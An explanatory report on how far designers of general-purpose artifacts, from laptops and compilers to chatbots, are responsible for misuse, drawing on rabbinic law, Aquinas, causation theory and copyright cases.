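# General-purpose artifacts and their designers' responsibility for misuse

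## What do "general-purpose" and "responsible" mean here?

A general-purpose artifact is a made thing, such as a knife, a personal computer or an AI chatbot, that serves many different purposes without being redesigned. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how much responsibility designers bear when people use such things to do wrong. Makers often hold that misuse is the user's responsibility. Their critics answer that anyone who makes a thing useful for almost everything can foresee that some of its uses will be harmful. Misuse here means deliberately using an artifact to do wrong, which is different from a malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) includes the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that malfunctioned and massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, though none of its operators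 meant any harm.

Suppose a burglar uses a laptop to find an empty house by checking which families on a street have posted holiday photographs, then opens its front door with a lock-pick. Both tools help her, and on some nights the laptop may well help more. Yet most people would say that the maker of the lock-pick should think about this kind of misuse and that the maker of the laptop hardly needs to. American law also treats the two products differently. Anyone can order a laptop, but under the U.S. Code's *Title 39—Postal Service*, nobody may mail a lock-picking device except to a lock manufacturer or distributor, a bona fide locksmith, a bona fide repossessor, or a vehicle manufacturer or dealer.

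"General" can refer to at least three facts about an artifact, and "responsible" to at least four relations between a person and a harm. The natural explanation, that the laptop is general and the lock-pick is not, could therefore mean a dozen things.

### Three senses of "general"

Generality in the proper sense is the range of different purposes an artifact serves. A lock-pick opens locks, whereas people can use a laptop to do accounts, watch films, write letters or help commit a burglary.

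Another is the share of the artifact's actual uses in a year that are harmful. An artifact's range does not determine this share. A lock-pick has a narrow range, but its harmful share is also low if nearly all picks belong to locksmiths and hobbyists. The share, in turn, does not determine the total number of harmful uses. Convicted burglars report carrying screwdrivers more often than lock-picks, so screwdrivers probably figure in more break-ins, even though break-ins are a tiny fraction of screwdriver use. If one use in a million is harmful, a billion uses still include a thousand harmful ones.

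The remaining fact is how far users can reshape the artifact. Moor (1985), a philosopher, argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* that this sets computers apart from other technology. Computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can mold them to do any activity that someone can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical operations connecting them. They are malleable syntactically because a programmer can vary the number and kind of the machine's states and operations. They are also malleable semantically because the states can stand for anything, so the same pattern of on and off may represent a wage, a chess position or the code to a door. Moor therefore considered the computer the nearest thing we have to a universal tool, limited largely by our own creativity. One of his examples shows how the same property allows misuse. A programmer at a bank noticed that calculating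 interest left fractions of a cent over after rounding, and instructed the computer to pay them into his own account. The computer was not sold for stealing, but he could use it that way by giving it new instructions.

Courts have had to distinguish these facts when deciding what counts as a burglar's tool. In the Supreme Court of Oregon's *State v. Warner* (1985), the defendant had pried the lock off a barn door with a steel signpost seven and a half feet long. If the post was a burglar's tool, the maximum sentence rose from five years to twenty. Oregon's statute covered tools "adapted, designed or commonly used" for forcible entry, and the judges held that the post did not qualify just because it could open a barn and had been used to do so. Nobody had designed it for break-ins, the defendant had not altered it, and no witness had testified that burglars commonly use signposts.

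"Commonly used" is ambiguous, because a tool may be common in burglaries even if few of its uses are burglaries. Alaska's legislature left the phrase out of its test, according to a judicial opinion on FindLaw, to avoid making criminals of people who own ordinary tools. In Massachusetts, by contrast, the model jury instruction *Possession of Burglarious Tools* (2009) counts a screwdriver or a kitchen knife as a burglary tool if it can be used to break in and the defendant keeps it for that purpose. These rules mostly concern the person holding the tool, though the Massachusetts statute also punishes making one. They show that lawmakers who wanted to single out dangerous tools found capability alone too broad a test.

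Four artifacts recur in this report, and they rank differently on the three scales. A hammer has a modest range, a tiny harmful share and almost no malleability, since an owner who grinds down its face still has a hammer. A compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a machine can execute, serves as many purposes as there are programs to write. Some of those programs are malicious, presumably a small fraction. Users seldom alter the compiler itself, but they use it to reshape the computer, so it ranks high on malleability, though indirectly.

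A face-recognition program is harder to classify because it does one thing, matching faces to identities, but people use it for several purposes, from sorting family photographs to looking for terrorists at a border. A buyer can choose whose faces to load and how close a match to accept, but cannot make the program do unrelated work such as payroll. People who agree on every fact may still disagree about what share of its uses is harmful. In 2018, some Amazon employees objected to selling such software to the police because they feared for privacy and expected it to make the police more militarized. They would count as harmful many uses that a police chief would count as good.

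A present-day chatbot has an enormous range, and its users can reshape it with ordinary sentences instead of programming. We can only guess what share of its use is harmful until somebody samples the conversations and judges which ones do wrong. In *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2019) discuss an earlier chatbot, Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter and malicious users trained to produce racist and antisemitic posts. They class Tay as special-purpose because its slogan might have been "a chatbot talking to Internet users." If they are right, Tay had a narrow range but was still highly malleable.

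The slogan test has a weakness. A compiler also has a slogan ("turning source code into machine code"), so the test would class it as special-purpose, which is not how Wolf and colleagues treat it. Almost anything looks narrow if one describes its function and broad if one lists what people do with it. Defining generality as a range of purposes means judging an artifact by that list, which makes the compiler and the modern chatbot very general, the face-recognition program somewhat general, and the lock-pick hardly general at all.

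### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four kinds of responsibility: the duties of a role, causal responsibility, legal liability, and the mental capacity to be answerable. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies Hart's list to computing. A slightly different division is more useful for misuse: causing a harm, being to blame for it, owing compensation for it, and having a duty to take precautions against it. The laptop example shows that each of these can be true without the others.

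Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish. If the burglar would not have found the empty house without her laptop, the laptop's maker is among the causes of the burglary. So is the family that posted its photographs, even if neither the maker nor the family did anything wrong.

To blame someone is to find them at fault for a harm that has happened. Most accounts, according to the later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, require a causal connection, some ability to know what might follow, and the freedom to have acted otherwise. The philosopher Joel Feinberg added that the harm must be of the same sort as the one the faulty act made likely. Suppose a laptop maker knowingly sold laptops with batteries that catch fire, and a burglar used one to help commit a burglary. The maker did wrong and its product contributed to the burglary, but the maker is not to blame for the burglary,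 because bad batteries make fires likely, not break-ins.

Someone may owe compensation without being at fault. Under strict liability, a victim can recover from a producer without proving fault. A legislature could also charge every computer maker a small sum per machine to compensate victims of crimes committed with computers. The laptop's maker would then owe money for the burglary even though nobody blamed it. Conversely, a maker may be at fault and owe nothing because a statute shields it from claims.

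A duty of precaution requires a maker to take reasonable steps against harms that may happen, and it can apply before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a maker learns of a flaw that lets strangers switch on its laptops' cameras, which a burglar could use to check whether anyone is home. The maker ought to repair the flaw even if no burglar has thought of this yet. If it sends out a repair promptly, but one owner ignores the update and a burglar uses that laptop's camera to choose when to break in, the maker has met its duty and is not to blame, although its product was part of the cause.

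If the maker had known of the flaw and done nothing, the neglected duty would become a ground for blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work Wolf and colleagues draw on, extends responsibility to people who were only one significant cause among several and who did harm unintentionally, through carelessness. Duty and blame are therefore distinct but connected, which matters for the dispute over generality. Blaming the laptop maker for the camera also does not reduce the burglar's responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to divide up. As John Ladd, another writer on computing ethics, put it, one person's being responsible does not mean that others are not.

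### What the designer knows, who acts in between, and what difference the artifact makes

A company that sells a million laptops can be certain that some buyers will commit fraud with them, but it doesn't know that one particular buyer will cheat her neighbor in March. The company foresees the fraud by type, meaning it knows that harms of that kind will occur, but not by instance, which would mean knowing who will do what to whom. A shop assistant who hears the buyer explain her plan does foresee it by instance. New York's law on burglar's tools, in the text published by FindLaw, covers people who possess such a tool with intent to use it or with "knowledge that some person intends to use the same" for a crime. That knowledge is close to foresight by instance, and general awareness that burglars exist would not meet the requirement. Designers of very general artifacts usually have a great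 deal of foresight by type and almost none by instance, and much of the later argument is about how much foresight by type matters without foresight by instance.

An intervening agent is a person whose free choice stands between the designer's act and the harm. The burglar is one, because the maker sold a laptop but she decided to rob a house. There is no intervening agent when a battery catches fire on a desk. Even when there is one, the designer may have made that person's choice easier or more tempting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, technology can shape what people do without determining it, and people often use a thing in ways its designers never foresaw. One of the main disputes is whether someone else's free choice reduces the designer's responsibility.

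Marginal contribution is the harm that occurs with the artifact beyond what would have occurred without it. Suppose a town has 103 burglaries in a year, and burglars used laptops to plan 40 of them. Without laptops, most of those burglars would have walked the streets looking for dark windows, and the town would have had 100 burglaries. The laptops' marginal contribution is 3 burglaries, not 40. Police files can supply the figure of 40, but someone has to estimate how many burglaries would have happened without laptops. People who want to blame laptops will be tempted to estimate that number differently from people who want to defend them.

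### The two views

The weakening view is that the more general an artifact is, the less responsible its designer is for its misuse. Wolf and colleagues defend a version of this view for software. They suggest that, when tracing responsibility for a later wrong, we should more often treat general-purpose software as a fixed part of the background, so that its developers bear no responsibility. Developers of special-purpose software should more often bear some. Wolf and colleagues offer this as a tendency. They weigh generality along with four other features: closeness to the hardware, risk, the sensitivity of the data, and how far the developers know or control the future users. None of the five automatically outranks the rest.

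On the strengthening view, the more general an artifact is, the more its designer must foresee and guard against. The maker of a tool that helps with nearly any purpose would, on this view, have to guard against more harmful uses than the maker of a lock-pick.

One can reject both views, since generality might make no difference in itself. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find the appeal to generality intuitive at first but then puzzling, because it is unclear why a technology's other uses should override its harmful ones. They nonetheless identify six factors that explain when the appeal is persuasive.

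The two views contradict each other only if they are about the same thing, and they may not be. People who defend the weakening view tend to ask about blame, such as whether the laptop's maker is at fault for a particular burglary, while people who defend the strengthening view tend to ask about precaution, such as what the maker of millions of laptops ought to do to prevent future burglaries. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent 2011) distinguishes six concepts of responsibility, explains how they relate, and uses the taxonomy to identify several common sources of disputes about responsibility. This dispute may arise partly because one side is talking about blame and the other about precaution. The two sides may also mean different things by "general," with one picturing a low harmful share and the other a wide range or high malleability.

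Still, separating the kinds of responsibility may not resolve the disagreement. Anyone who holds both that generality reduces blame and that it adds to the duty of precaution has to explain why the added duty does not restore the blame. A designer who neglects a duty of precaution can be to blame for the harm that follows, as with the camera, so if generality requires more precautions, it also creates more ways to be at fault.

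## What did older moral rules say about tools with good and bad uses?

Two older texts give definite answers about supplying tools to wrongdoers: the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law that rabbis compiled in Palestine in the late second century, and the *Summa Theologiae*, by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas.

### The craftsman in the seventh year

Biblical law required Jewish farmers in the Land of Israel to leave their fields unworked every seventh year. Whatever grew by itself was ownerless, and anyone could gather a modest share to eat. This created a problem for toolmakers, because some of their customers meant to farm anyway.

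Mishnah Sheviit 5:6 sets out which tools a craftsman may sell during the sabbatical year, when the law forbade plowing outright. As translated by Newman (2020) in *The Sanctity of the Seventh Year*, he may not sell a plow and its accessories, a yoke, a pitchfork or a mattock, but he may sell a hand sickle, a reaping sickle, or a wagon and its accessories. The general rule is that he must not sell a tool whose only use that year is a transgression, but he may sell one that serves both forbidden and permitted work. Obadiah of Bertinoro, a fifteenth-century commentator whose notes accompany the text in *Mishnayos Sheviis Perek 5 Mishnah 6*, explained that sickles and wagons could be sold because a household could lawfully reap a little ownerless grain and cart it home, though it could not bring in enough to fill a storehouse.

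A plow has lawful uses in six years out of seven, and even in the seventh, the sabbatical year, a buyer may only want to store it until the eighth. So the rabbis of the Jerusalem Talmud, a later commentary on the Mishnah, read the ban on selling plows in the sabbatical year narrowly. In the text at Sefaria, an online library of Jewish writings, Rabbi Jonah limits the ban to buyers whom the seller suspects of breaking the sabbatical law. Whether a tool had only bad uses therefore depended on the date and the buyer as well as on the tool.

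The Talmud also permits a sale when the seller does not know the buyer's habits. The rabbis inferred this from the general rule about tools with both good and bad uses, apparently because they treated doubt about the buyer like doubt about the tool. The seller may rely on an innocent explanation as long as one is possible.

The Houses of Hillel and Shammai, two early rabbinic schools, disagreed about whether an unlikely lawful use was enough to permit a sale. Their dispute in Mishnah 5:8 concerns a cow trained for plowing. The House of Hillel allowed the sale because the buyer might slaughter the animal, but the House of Shammai did not. Slaughter was unlikely because a trained plow ox was usually worth much more than one sold for meat, and the Jerusalem Talmud acknowledges that people do not usually slaughter plowing cattle.

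The Shammaites' principle is less clear. Newman takes them to forbid the sale if there is any possibility that the buyer will plow with the cow. Applied consistently, that rule would also forbid the sale of sickles and most other things a farmer buys. According to *Mishnayos Sheviis Perek 5 Mishnah 8*, Bertinoro gave them a more moderate reason, that people don't slaughter a cow that is ready to plow. On his reading, they cared about what buyers normally do with such an animal, not everything a buyer might do.

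The rest of 5:8 follows the lenient Hillelite approach. A person may sell produce in the sowing season, even though the buyer could plant it. He may lend a measuring vessel to a man he knows has a threshing floor, and give small change to a man he knows employs laborers. In each case the supplier has some reason for suspicion but may still assume a permitted purpose. If the other party states a forbidden purpose, the supplier must refuse. Some rabbis were stricter. The Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, bars the sale of sabbatical produce to anyone under suspicion, even if he has not said he will sow it.

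A large order may also give a seller reason to suspect misuse. Under *Mishnayos Sheviis Perek 5 Mishnah 7*, a potter may sell a person five oil jars and fifteen wine jars, because that is what people usually need for ownerless produce. A customer who wants fifty has probably gathered more than his share, though the potter may sell him more if he gathered the extra lawfully. The limit works partly because people can tell the two kinds of jar apart. In the Talmud's discussion of whether a buyer might cheat by filling wine jars with oil, one rabbi replied that people could recognize the jars by their shape, and another said by their clay.

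In a passage of the Babylonian Talmud that appears in Sefaria's *Selling Weapons to Violent Regimes*, Rav Adda bar Ahava ruled that Jews may not sell blocks of iron to gentiles, because the buyers forge weapons from them. An objection follows that the same reasoning would also forbid selling them hoes and axes. Rav Zevid answered that the ruling concerned Indian iron, presumably because smiths wanted that kind chiefly for weapons. By then people were selling it anyway, and Rav Ashi defended them on the ground that the buyers were Persians, who protected the Jews. Block iron has no fixed form and is the nearest thing in these passages to a general-purpose product. The rabbis worried about it because people could make almost anything from it, and they did not treat that versatility as an excuse for the seller. The objection about hoes also shows that they saw how hard it is to limit a ban once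 it covers anything a buyer could reshape.

These duties apply mostly when someone supplies the tool. Rabbi Yohanan held that someone who lends out a measuring vessel and later sees the borrower measuring a forbidden crop with it need not say anything. Under Mishnah 5:9, a woman may lend a sieve or a millstone to a neighbor she suspects of breaking the sabbatical law, but she may not take part by sifting or grinding with her.

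### Aquinas on idols and swords

Aquinas discussed makers' responsibility for how their products are used while asking whether women sin by adorning themselves. One consideration was that, if they do, the people who make the adornments would seem to sin as well. His reply, translated in New Advent's *Question 169. Modesty in the outward apparel*, distinguishes between crafts by their products. A maker of idols sins because nobody can use an idol without sinning, and the maker directly gives others the occasion to sin. A maker of swords or arrows does not sin by practicing his craft, because people can use these things well or badly.

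A sword has few uses, so it is not a general-purpose artifact. Its good uses are much like its bad ones, since a soldier in a just war and a murderer both use it to wound people. Aquinas excused the swordsmith because the same act can be right or wrong depending on who does it and why, not because swords have many uses.

Aquinas then wrote that crafts whose products people mostly use badly are not unlawful in themselves, but that the governing authority should remove them from the state, a view he credited to Plato. The Latin text in BKV's *Articulus 2* confirms that this task belongs to the office of the ruler (*per officium principis*). The English translators wrote "for the most part" for *ut pluries*, but *pluries* on its own can mean just "often", so Aquinas may not have required that most uses be bad.

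On either reading, a craftsman may be innocent while practicing a trade that a good ruler would shut down. Aquinas did not blame the craftsman, but made the ruler responsible for taking precautions. He did not discuss what a craftsman should do if he notices that most of his customers are doing wrong and the ruler has not acted.

He concluded that those who produce women's adornments do not sin, except perhaps by inventing things that are superfluous and fantastic. This exception is about design, since a craftsman in a lawful trade can still do wrong in what he chooses to add to the product.

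### Three tests, none of which counts uses

These passages contain three tests. Under the test of exclusive use, a thing is ruled out if it has no permitted use, as with the plow and the idol. Under the test of known purpose, a sale is forbidden if the supplier knows that this buyer intends a forbidden use, so even a sickle can't be sold to a buyer who has announced that he will fill a storehouse. The test of prevailing use depends on what people mostly do with the thing. Aquinas left this test to the ruler, and on Bertinoro's reading the House of Shammai applied it to the cow.

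The tests can give different results for the same object. The plowing cow passes the exclusive-use test because the buyer can eat it, but fails the prevailing-use test because he almost certainly won't. A sword that an angry man wants to use to kill his brother passes the exclusive-use test but fails the known-purpose test.

None of the tests depends on how many uses a thing has, and the only numbers in the Mishnah passage are counts of jars. Under exclusive use, one permitted use is enough to change the result, and further uses make no difference. Known purpose concerns a single buyer. Prevailing use concerns the share of use that is harmful, which an artifact's range does not determine. So neither text supports the full weakening view, that responsibility falls steadily as an artifact becomes more general. Neither supports the strengthening view, though the ruling on iron leans toward it.

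The older rules still offer some support for the view that generality weakens a maker's responsibility. The more uses a thing has, the likelier it is that at least one is permitted, and the less a seller can infer about a buyer's plans. A craftsman can be fairly sure why a man is buying a plow in the seventh year, when plowing is forbidden, but can infer much less if the man buys rope. Generality is therefore a rough sign that the rules will permit a sale, though not an excuse in itself. This argument depends on what sellers can know, and modern arguments for excusing makers use it too.

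### The tests applied to a chatbot

A single permitted use, such as translating a recipe, is enough for a modern chatbot to pass the test of exclusive use. But a chatbot produces something new for each request, and some of what it could produce, such as a message written to trick a widow out of her savings, has no permitted use. The rabbis let the craftsman sell the sickle but not the plow, and they had no case of a tool that makes sickles and plows on demand. Nearly every chatbot passes if the test applies to the chatbot as a whole, but if it applies to each answer, the maker has to look at the answers one by one, and the product's general range of uses no longer matters.

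The rule about known purpose is clear when a user types out a plan to rob her neighbor and asks for help. A shopkeeper who heard the plan would have to refuse, and a company that had read it should presumably refuse too. But often nobody at the company has read it, and the rabbis did not have to decide whether a company knows what a customer has told only its software. A careful user also won't reveal her plan.

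The ruling on strangers is also difficult to apply to a company with many users. Suppose one buyer in a thousand intends to do wrong. A craftsman who sells ten plows to strangers has about a 1 percent chance of selling to such a buyer, so he can reasonably give each customer the benefit of the doubt. A company with a million users is in the laptop maker's position. It can still assume that any given user is probably honest, but it knows that some are not. The Jerusalem Talmud's ruling permits each individual sale but does not address a policy of selling to everyone.

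The potter's limit looks more promising, since a company can count requests much as the potter counted jars. A user who wants ten thousand slightly different letters that appear to come from a bank probably does not work for the bank, but might be testing a spam filter. The potter knew roughly how much wine a household makes, and there is no comparable figure for a chatbot. A chatbot's output also has no equivalent of the different clays that distinguished the potter's jars, so a user can ask for a harmless-looking text and put it to another purpose.

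A chatbot would easily pass the test of prevailing use if, as seems likely, most conversations are about homework, office work and the like. That result is not very informative, because the test gives a cheating student's essay the same weight as help with a poison, although one case of poisoning may matter more than a million such essays. The result also depends on whether the test is applied to the whole product or to a single feature. Suppose a chatbot can imitate a stranger's voice, and most people who use that feature are committing fraud. The maker has nothing to answer for if the whole product is judged, but if the feature is judged separately, Aquinas would want the ruler to remove it and might think the maker at fault for inventing something superfluous. His text does not settle which of these to judge, or what the maker owes in a country whose ruler has made no decision.

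American copyright law has a test similar in structure to the Mishnah's general rule. In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that selling a video recorder does not make the seller liable for customers' illegal copying if the machine is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court declined to say how much use is enough. It is more lenient than the rabbis toward suppliers who know a customer's purpose. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), it held that an internet provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows to be infringing copyright.

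## Why might generality weaken the designer's responsibility?

If a burglar plans a break-in on her laptop, the laptop's maker can offer four excuses: she chose to commit the burglary, the maker couldn't have known she would, it designed the laptop for other purposes, and nobody knows how to build one that keeps all the benefits but can't help a burglar. People who think generality weakens the designer's responsibility usually rely on some mixture of these. Each has some force, but an excuse supports their view only if it gets stronger as the artifact gets more general. An excuse that works just as well for the maker of a lock-pick doesn't depend on generality.

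### The user chose to do it

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known version of this argument in *Causation in the Law*, which examines how ordinary people single out "the cause" of an event from the many conditions it depended on. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers 2018) sets out the two main principles they found. First, people look for something abnormal. They blame a house fire on a short circuit rather than on the oxygen in the air, though they might well name oxygen if the fire broke out in a laboratory that normally keeps it out. Second, people look for choices. Hart and Honoré thought that if someone freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits a situation that another person created, the later act breaks the causal connection between the earlier person and the harm, even if that act was probable. On their view, a laptop maker could think burglaries quite likely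 and still not cause any.

They described a similar rule in criminal law, under which such an intervention by a second person "is normally held to relieve the first actor of criminal responsibility" (quoted in Bazargan-Forward 2016, *Accountability and Intervening Agency*). The rule applies only if the second person intends the harm or recklessly risks it, and is not acting in concert with the first. It therefore protects the laptop maker but not a burglar's getaway driver, who acts in concert with the burglar.

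Many legal scholars doubt that judges who appeal to common sense about causes are following any principle. One of them, Jane Stapleton, called such appeals "an empty slogan". Summers thinks the critics gave up too soon, because experiments in psychology support both of Hart and Honoré's principles. But those experiments studied how people pick out causes, and a maker who did not "cause" a harm in that sense might still be at fault for it. Sanford Kadish, a criminal lawyer whom Bazargan-Forward quotes, thought we have an ingrained habit of blaming people less when the harm comes about through someone else's decision, and admitted that its source is "a bit mysterious".

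The philosopher Michael Zimmerman concluded in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985) that there is nothing special about intervening agents. He tentatively suggested that the first person's responsibility is reduced because other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control. Two of Bazargan-Forward's cases illustrate the point. In one, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In the other, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake when gales are on the way, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into something. If the damage was equally foreseeable in both cases, it is hard to see why the worker should be less to blame in the first.

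Bazargan-Forward has a different explanation of why the vandal seems so much worse than the worker. The vandal wrongs both the owner of the damaged property and the worker, whose mistake the vandal turns into a contribution to a crime. This would explain our anger at the vandal without excusing the worker. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether the vandal's involvement makes the worker's conduct less bad.

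Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, goes further, using characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered Omar's lover, knowing there is an 80 percent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone as a result. Omar freely decides to kill him. Blomberg argues that Omar is fully to blame for the killing, and that Stringer is too, just as he would be if he had fired a shot himself with an 80 percent chance of success. Blomberg says the law would let Stringer go, but he thinks there may be policy reasons for this that have no bearing on blame.

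A laptop maker is not much like Stringer, because it does not want anyone to commit burglary. Blomberg chose a case in which Stringer intends the wrongdoing because it supports his view most strongly. But he also thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing is partly to blame for it. If so, whether the maker is partly to blame for a burglary depends on whether it was careless, not on whether the burglar chose freely.

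Experiments can show how widely people share the intuition, but not whether it is right. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, gave 90 people in Britain a story in which Adam instructs a hired man, Ben, to attack a woman, who dies of her injuries. When participants could rate each man freely on scales from 0 to 100, they gave Ben an average of 91.0 for blame and Adam 83.4. The gap was wider for causal responsibility, where Ben averaged 89.9 and Adam 75.0. The two blame scores total far more than 100, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount of blame between the men.

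In a second experiment with 99 people, some read a version in which the woman survived with a damaged leg and later died when the injury made her fall down the stairs. These participants held both men less causally responsible, but the average ratings stayed above 75, and the drop in blame was not statistically significant. The difference in blame between Adam and Ben was not significant either, although it reappeared when the researchers pooled the data on the original story from both experiments. A third experiment varied what each man intended. Participants softened their judgments only of Adam, and only when he had not intended the woman to die.

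That last result is the most relevant to toolmakers, who rarely intend the harm. But Adam ordered an attack, which no laptop maker does, and because he and Ben acted in concert, Hart and Honoré's rule would not have covered him anyway. The experiments suggest that people blame someone slightly less if he acts earlier in the chain, and that they also consider his intentions. Nobody in the story made a tool, so the experiments give no direct evidence about designers.

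A burglar who opens a door with a lock-pick chooses as freely as one who studies holiday photographs on a laptop, so if her choice excuses one maker, it excuses both, regardless of how general their products are. A defender of the weakening view could reply that a general tool leaves more of the plan to the user. The burglar had to think of searching for holiday photographs, whereas a lock-pick leaves her little to invent. This is a reasonable point about laptops, but it doesn't apply to every general artifact. A burglar who types one sentence into a chatbot and gets back a complete plan has contributed less thought than she would need to pick a lock. The argument depends on how much of the harmful plan the user supplies, and a very general artifact can still supply most of it.

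### The designer could not have known

If Zimmerman is right, the first excuse rests on what the designer could foresee. A designer often makes decisions years before the misuse, which depends on what strangers choose to do. Wolf and colleagues add that prediction gets harder as software moves further downstream. If one program becomes part of a second, and the second part of a third, the first program's developer will struggle to guess who the final users are or what they are doing.

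Philosophers have a related dispute about responsibility for the results of one's own earlier acts. When a driver is too drunk to avoid a crash, we still blame him by tracing his responsibility back to his decision to drink. Manuel Vargas objected that many supposed cases of tracing fail because the person did not meet the knowledge condition for responsibility at the earlier time. Timpe (2018) replies in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that tracing looks much less troublesome once we think harder about what that condition requires. If Vargas is right, his objection would help a designer who pleads ignorance. The designer may have a better case than the drunk driver, since the designer has to predict other people's decisions and not just his own.

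The excuse is doubtful because we often blame people who foresaw only the type of harm that followed. A drunk driver, for example, does not know whom he will hit. Bazargan-Forward describes a man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing the guns out of his car window, one at a time, as he drives through a high-crime area. Somebody picks one up and commits a murder. It would be odd for the man to defend himself by saying he never learned the murderer's name. The law can also hold people responsible when they did not know who the particular wrongdoer would be. According to *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a credit card processor that loses its customers' data to a hacker cannot escape responsibility by calling the hack "adversarial" usage, because everyone expects it to anticipate hackers.

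Not knowing which person will do wrong may still matter indirectly, because it usually goes with a lower risk. Suppose a worker who leaves keys in a bulldozer creates a 10 percent chance that a vandal will take it, and a vandal who takes it has a 50 percent chance of damaging something. The worker has imposed a 5 percent risk and the vandal a 50 percent risk. Bazargan-Forward thinks this explains part of why we judge the later person more harshly, but he also gives a counterexample. Suppose an act has a 95 percent chance of prompting a reckless person to do something with a 95 percent chance of causing harm, and a 5 percent chance of prompting a cautious person to do it with only a 5 percent chance of causing harm. The first act imposes a risk of about 90 percent, far more than the cautious person would impose. The maker of a popular product is in a similar position, because it has so many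 customers.

Generality makes some difference to this argument because it makes the kinds of misuse harder to foresee. Ignorance about who will misuse a product comes from selling to strangers, not from generality. A lock-pick maker who sold by mail to anyone would know as little about his customers as a laptop company does. But he could list the likely misuses of his product in a minute or so, while a compiler writer could work on such a list for a month and still miss some.

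The weakening view is right about misuses that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and a very general artifact will have more of these. But the excuse covers only one kind of misuse at a time, and only until that misuse becomes known. The first laptop maker whose customers used holiday photographs to find empty houses could say it hadn't thought of this. Once the police have described the method in a newspaper, no laptop maker can use that excuse, however many other uses laptops have.

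### The designer meant it for something else

A designer who did foresee a misuse may answer that the product was not for that. The most developed account of what a product is "for" comes from two philosophers of technology, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. In *Developing Plans of Use*, Vermaas and Houkes (2003) propose that designing starts with users' goals. This is earlier than in the description engineers often give, in which designing turns a required function into a description of an object that performs it. The designer identifies the users' goals, then develops a plan, a series of actions by which a user can reach them. The plan typically involves handling an object, and designing that object is one part of the job. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, makes communicating the plan to users essential to design as well. A kettle, for example, comes with a plan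 that is roughly to fill it, switch it on and wait, even if nobody reads the instructions.

This account suggests a way for responsibility to pass from designer to user. The designer gives the user control over an object by telling her how to reach a goal with it. Suppose a kettle's designer communicates a plan for making tea. The designer bears some responsibility if the kettle explodes while the user is following that plan. But if she boils water to scald her brother, she is following a plan of her own. Houkes says that his analysis can accommodate creative use, and the scalding is an example of it.

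One difficulty with this excuse is that a good plan can have a bad purpose. *Use Plans* is a chapter summarizing the approach, which supplies standards for evaluating plans, particularly effectiveness and efficiency. A burglar's plan might meet both. The approach identifies which uses the designer had in mind, but we need a further principle to decide whether having only good uses in mind is enough to excuse the designer.

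The other difficulty is that communicating a plan takes little effort. An AI company facing complaints about copying answered that deliberately manipulating its models into reproducing their training texts was not an appropriate use and broke its terms of use. *The Files are in the Computer* compares this to the police captain in *Casablanca* who pretends to be shocked that there is gambling in the casino, and to the many pirate sites that remind visitors to respect copyright. A maker who knows that many customers ignore the stated plan can't rely on having stated it. However, the paper says that duties like the card processor's may or may not be appropriate for AI companies.

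*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a possible copyright regime in which courts would treat generative AI systems as creative tools like Photoshop. Users would have to make sure their outputs did not infringe copyright, and a strong version of the *Sony* rule on video recorders would shield the makers. The main difficulty would be systems designed specifically for infringement. Courts might follow *Grokster*, a Supreme Court case about file-sharing software, and hold liable anyone who gears a service to infringing or trains a model to be good at it. This exception depends on the maker's aim, so a company that tuned a very general model to copy novels would presumably lose its protection no matter how many other things the model could do.

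The designer of a narrow tool with a respectable purpose has this excuse too, and a better version of it. The plan for a hammer is to hit nails, and a murderer who uses one departs from that plan. As an artifact becomes more general, its designer has less of a plan to communicate. For a chatbot, the plan is roughly to type what one wants and read the answer. A fraudster who asks for a letter that will frighten a widow into sending money is following that plan exactly. The company can forbid such requests, but then it is relying on its terms of use rather than on the product's purpose. Generality damages this argument more clearly than it does the other three.

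### The good uses come with the bad

The remaining argument is that although the designer knew about the harmful uses, the good ones justify them. This works only if the good uses outweigh the harmful ones and nobody can remove the harmful uses without losing the good ones.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) clearly states the second step. A toaster can't be used to design a biological weapon, but it can't do much except make toast. People can adapt a personal computer to a huge range of tasks with the right setup and inputs, and for the same reason there is no simple and reliable way to stop anyone from ever using it to invade privacy, copy films or design a dangerous molecule. The computer scientist Ed Felten gave the name "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" to the hope of keeping that range of uses while preventing the harmful ones. The paper applies the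 same reasoning to generative AI.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the first step by comparing AI to electricity, telecommunications, the internet and the railroads. Nearly everything else in an economy depends on these platforms, and their providers have strong protection from lawsuits over misuse. The paper predicts that AI will become the same sort of platform. It also includes a parable in which a person finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to whoever drinks it, fences it off, and sells the water to people who cannot yet reason. The question is whether he should then be liable for everything anyone ever does with human intelligence.

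The seller in the parable surely does not owe unlimited compensation, but he could still have other duties. If he notices that water from one corner of the spring makes some drinkers violent and makes nobody any cleverer, he ought to stop selling it. He could not defend himself by listing the achievements of human intelligence, because people would have had all of them without that water.

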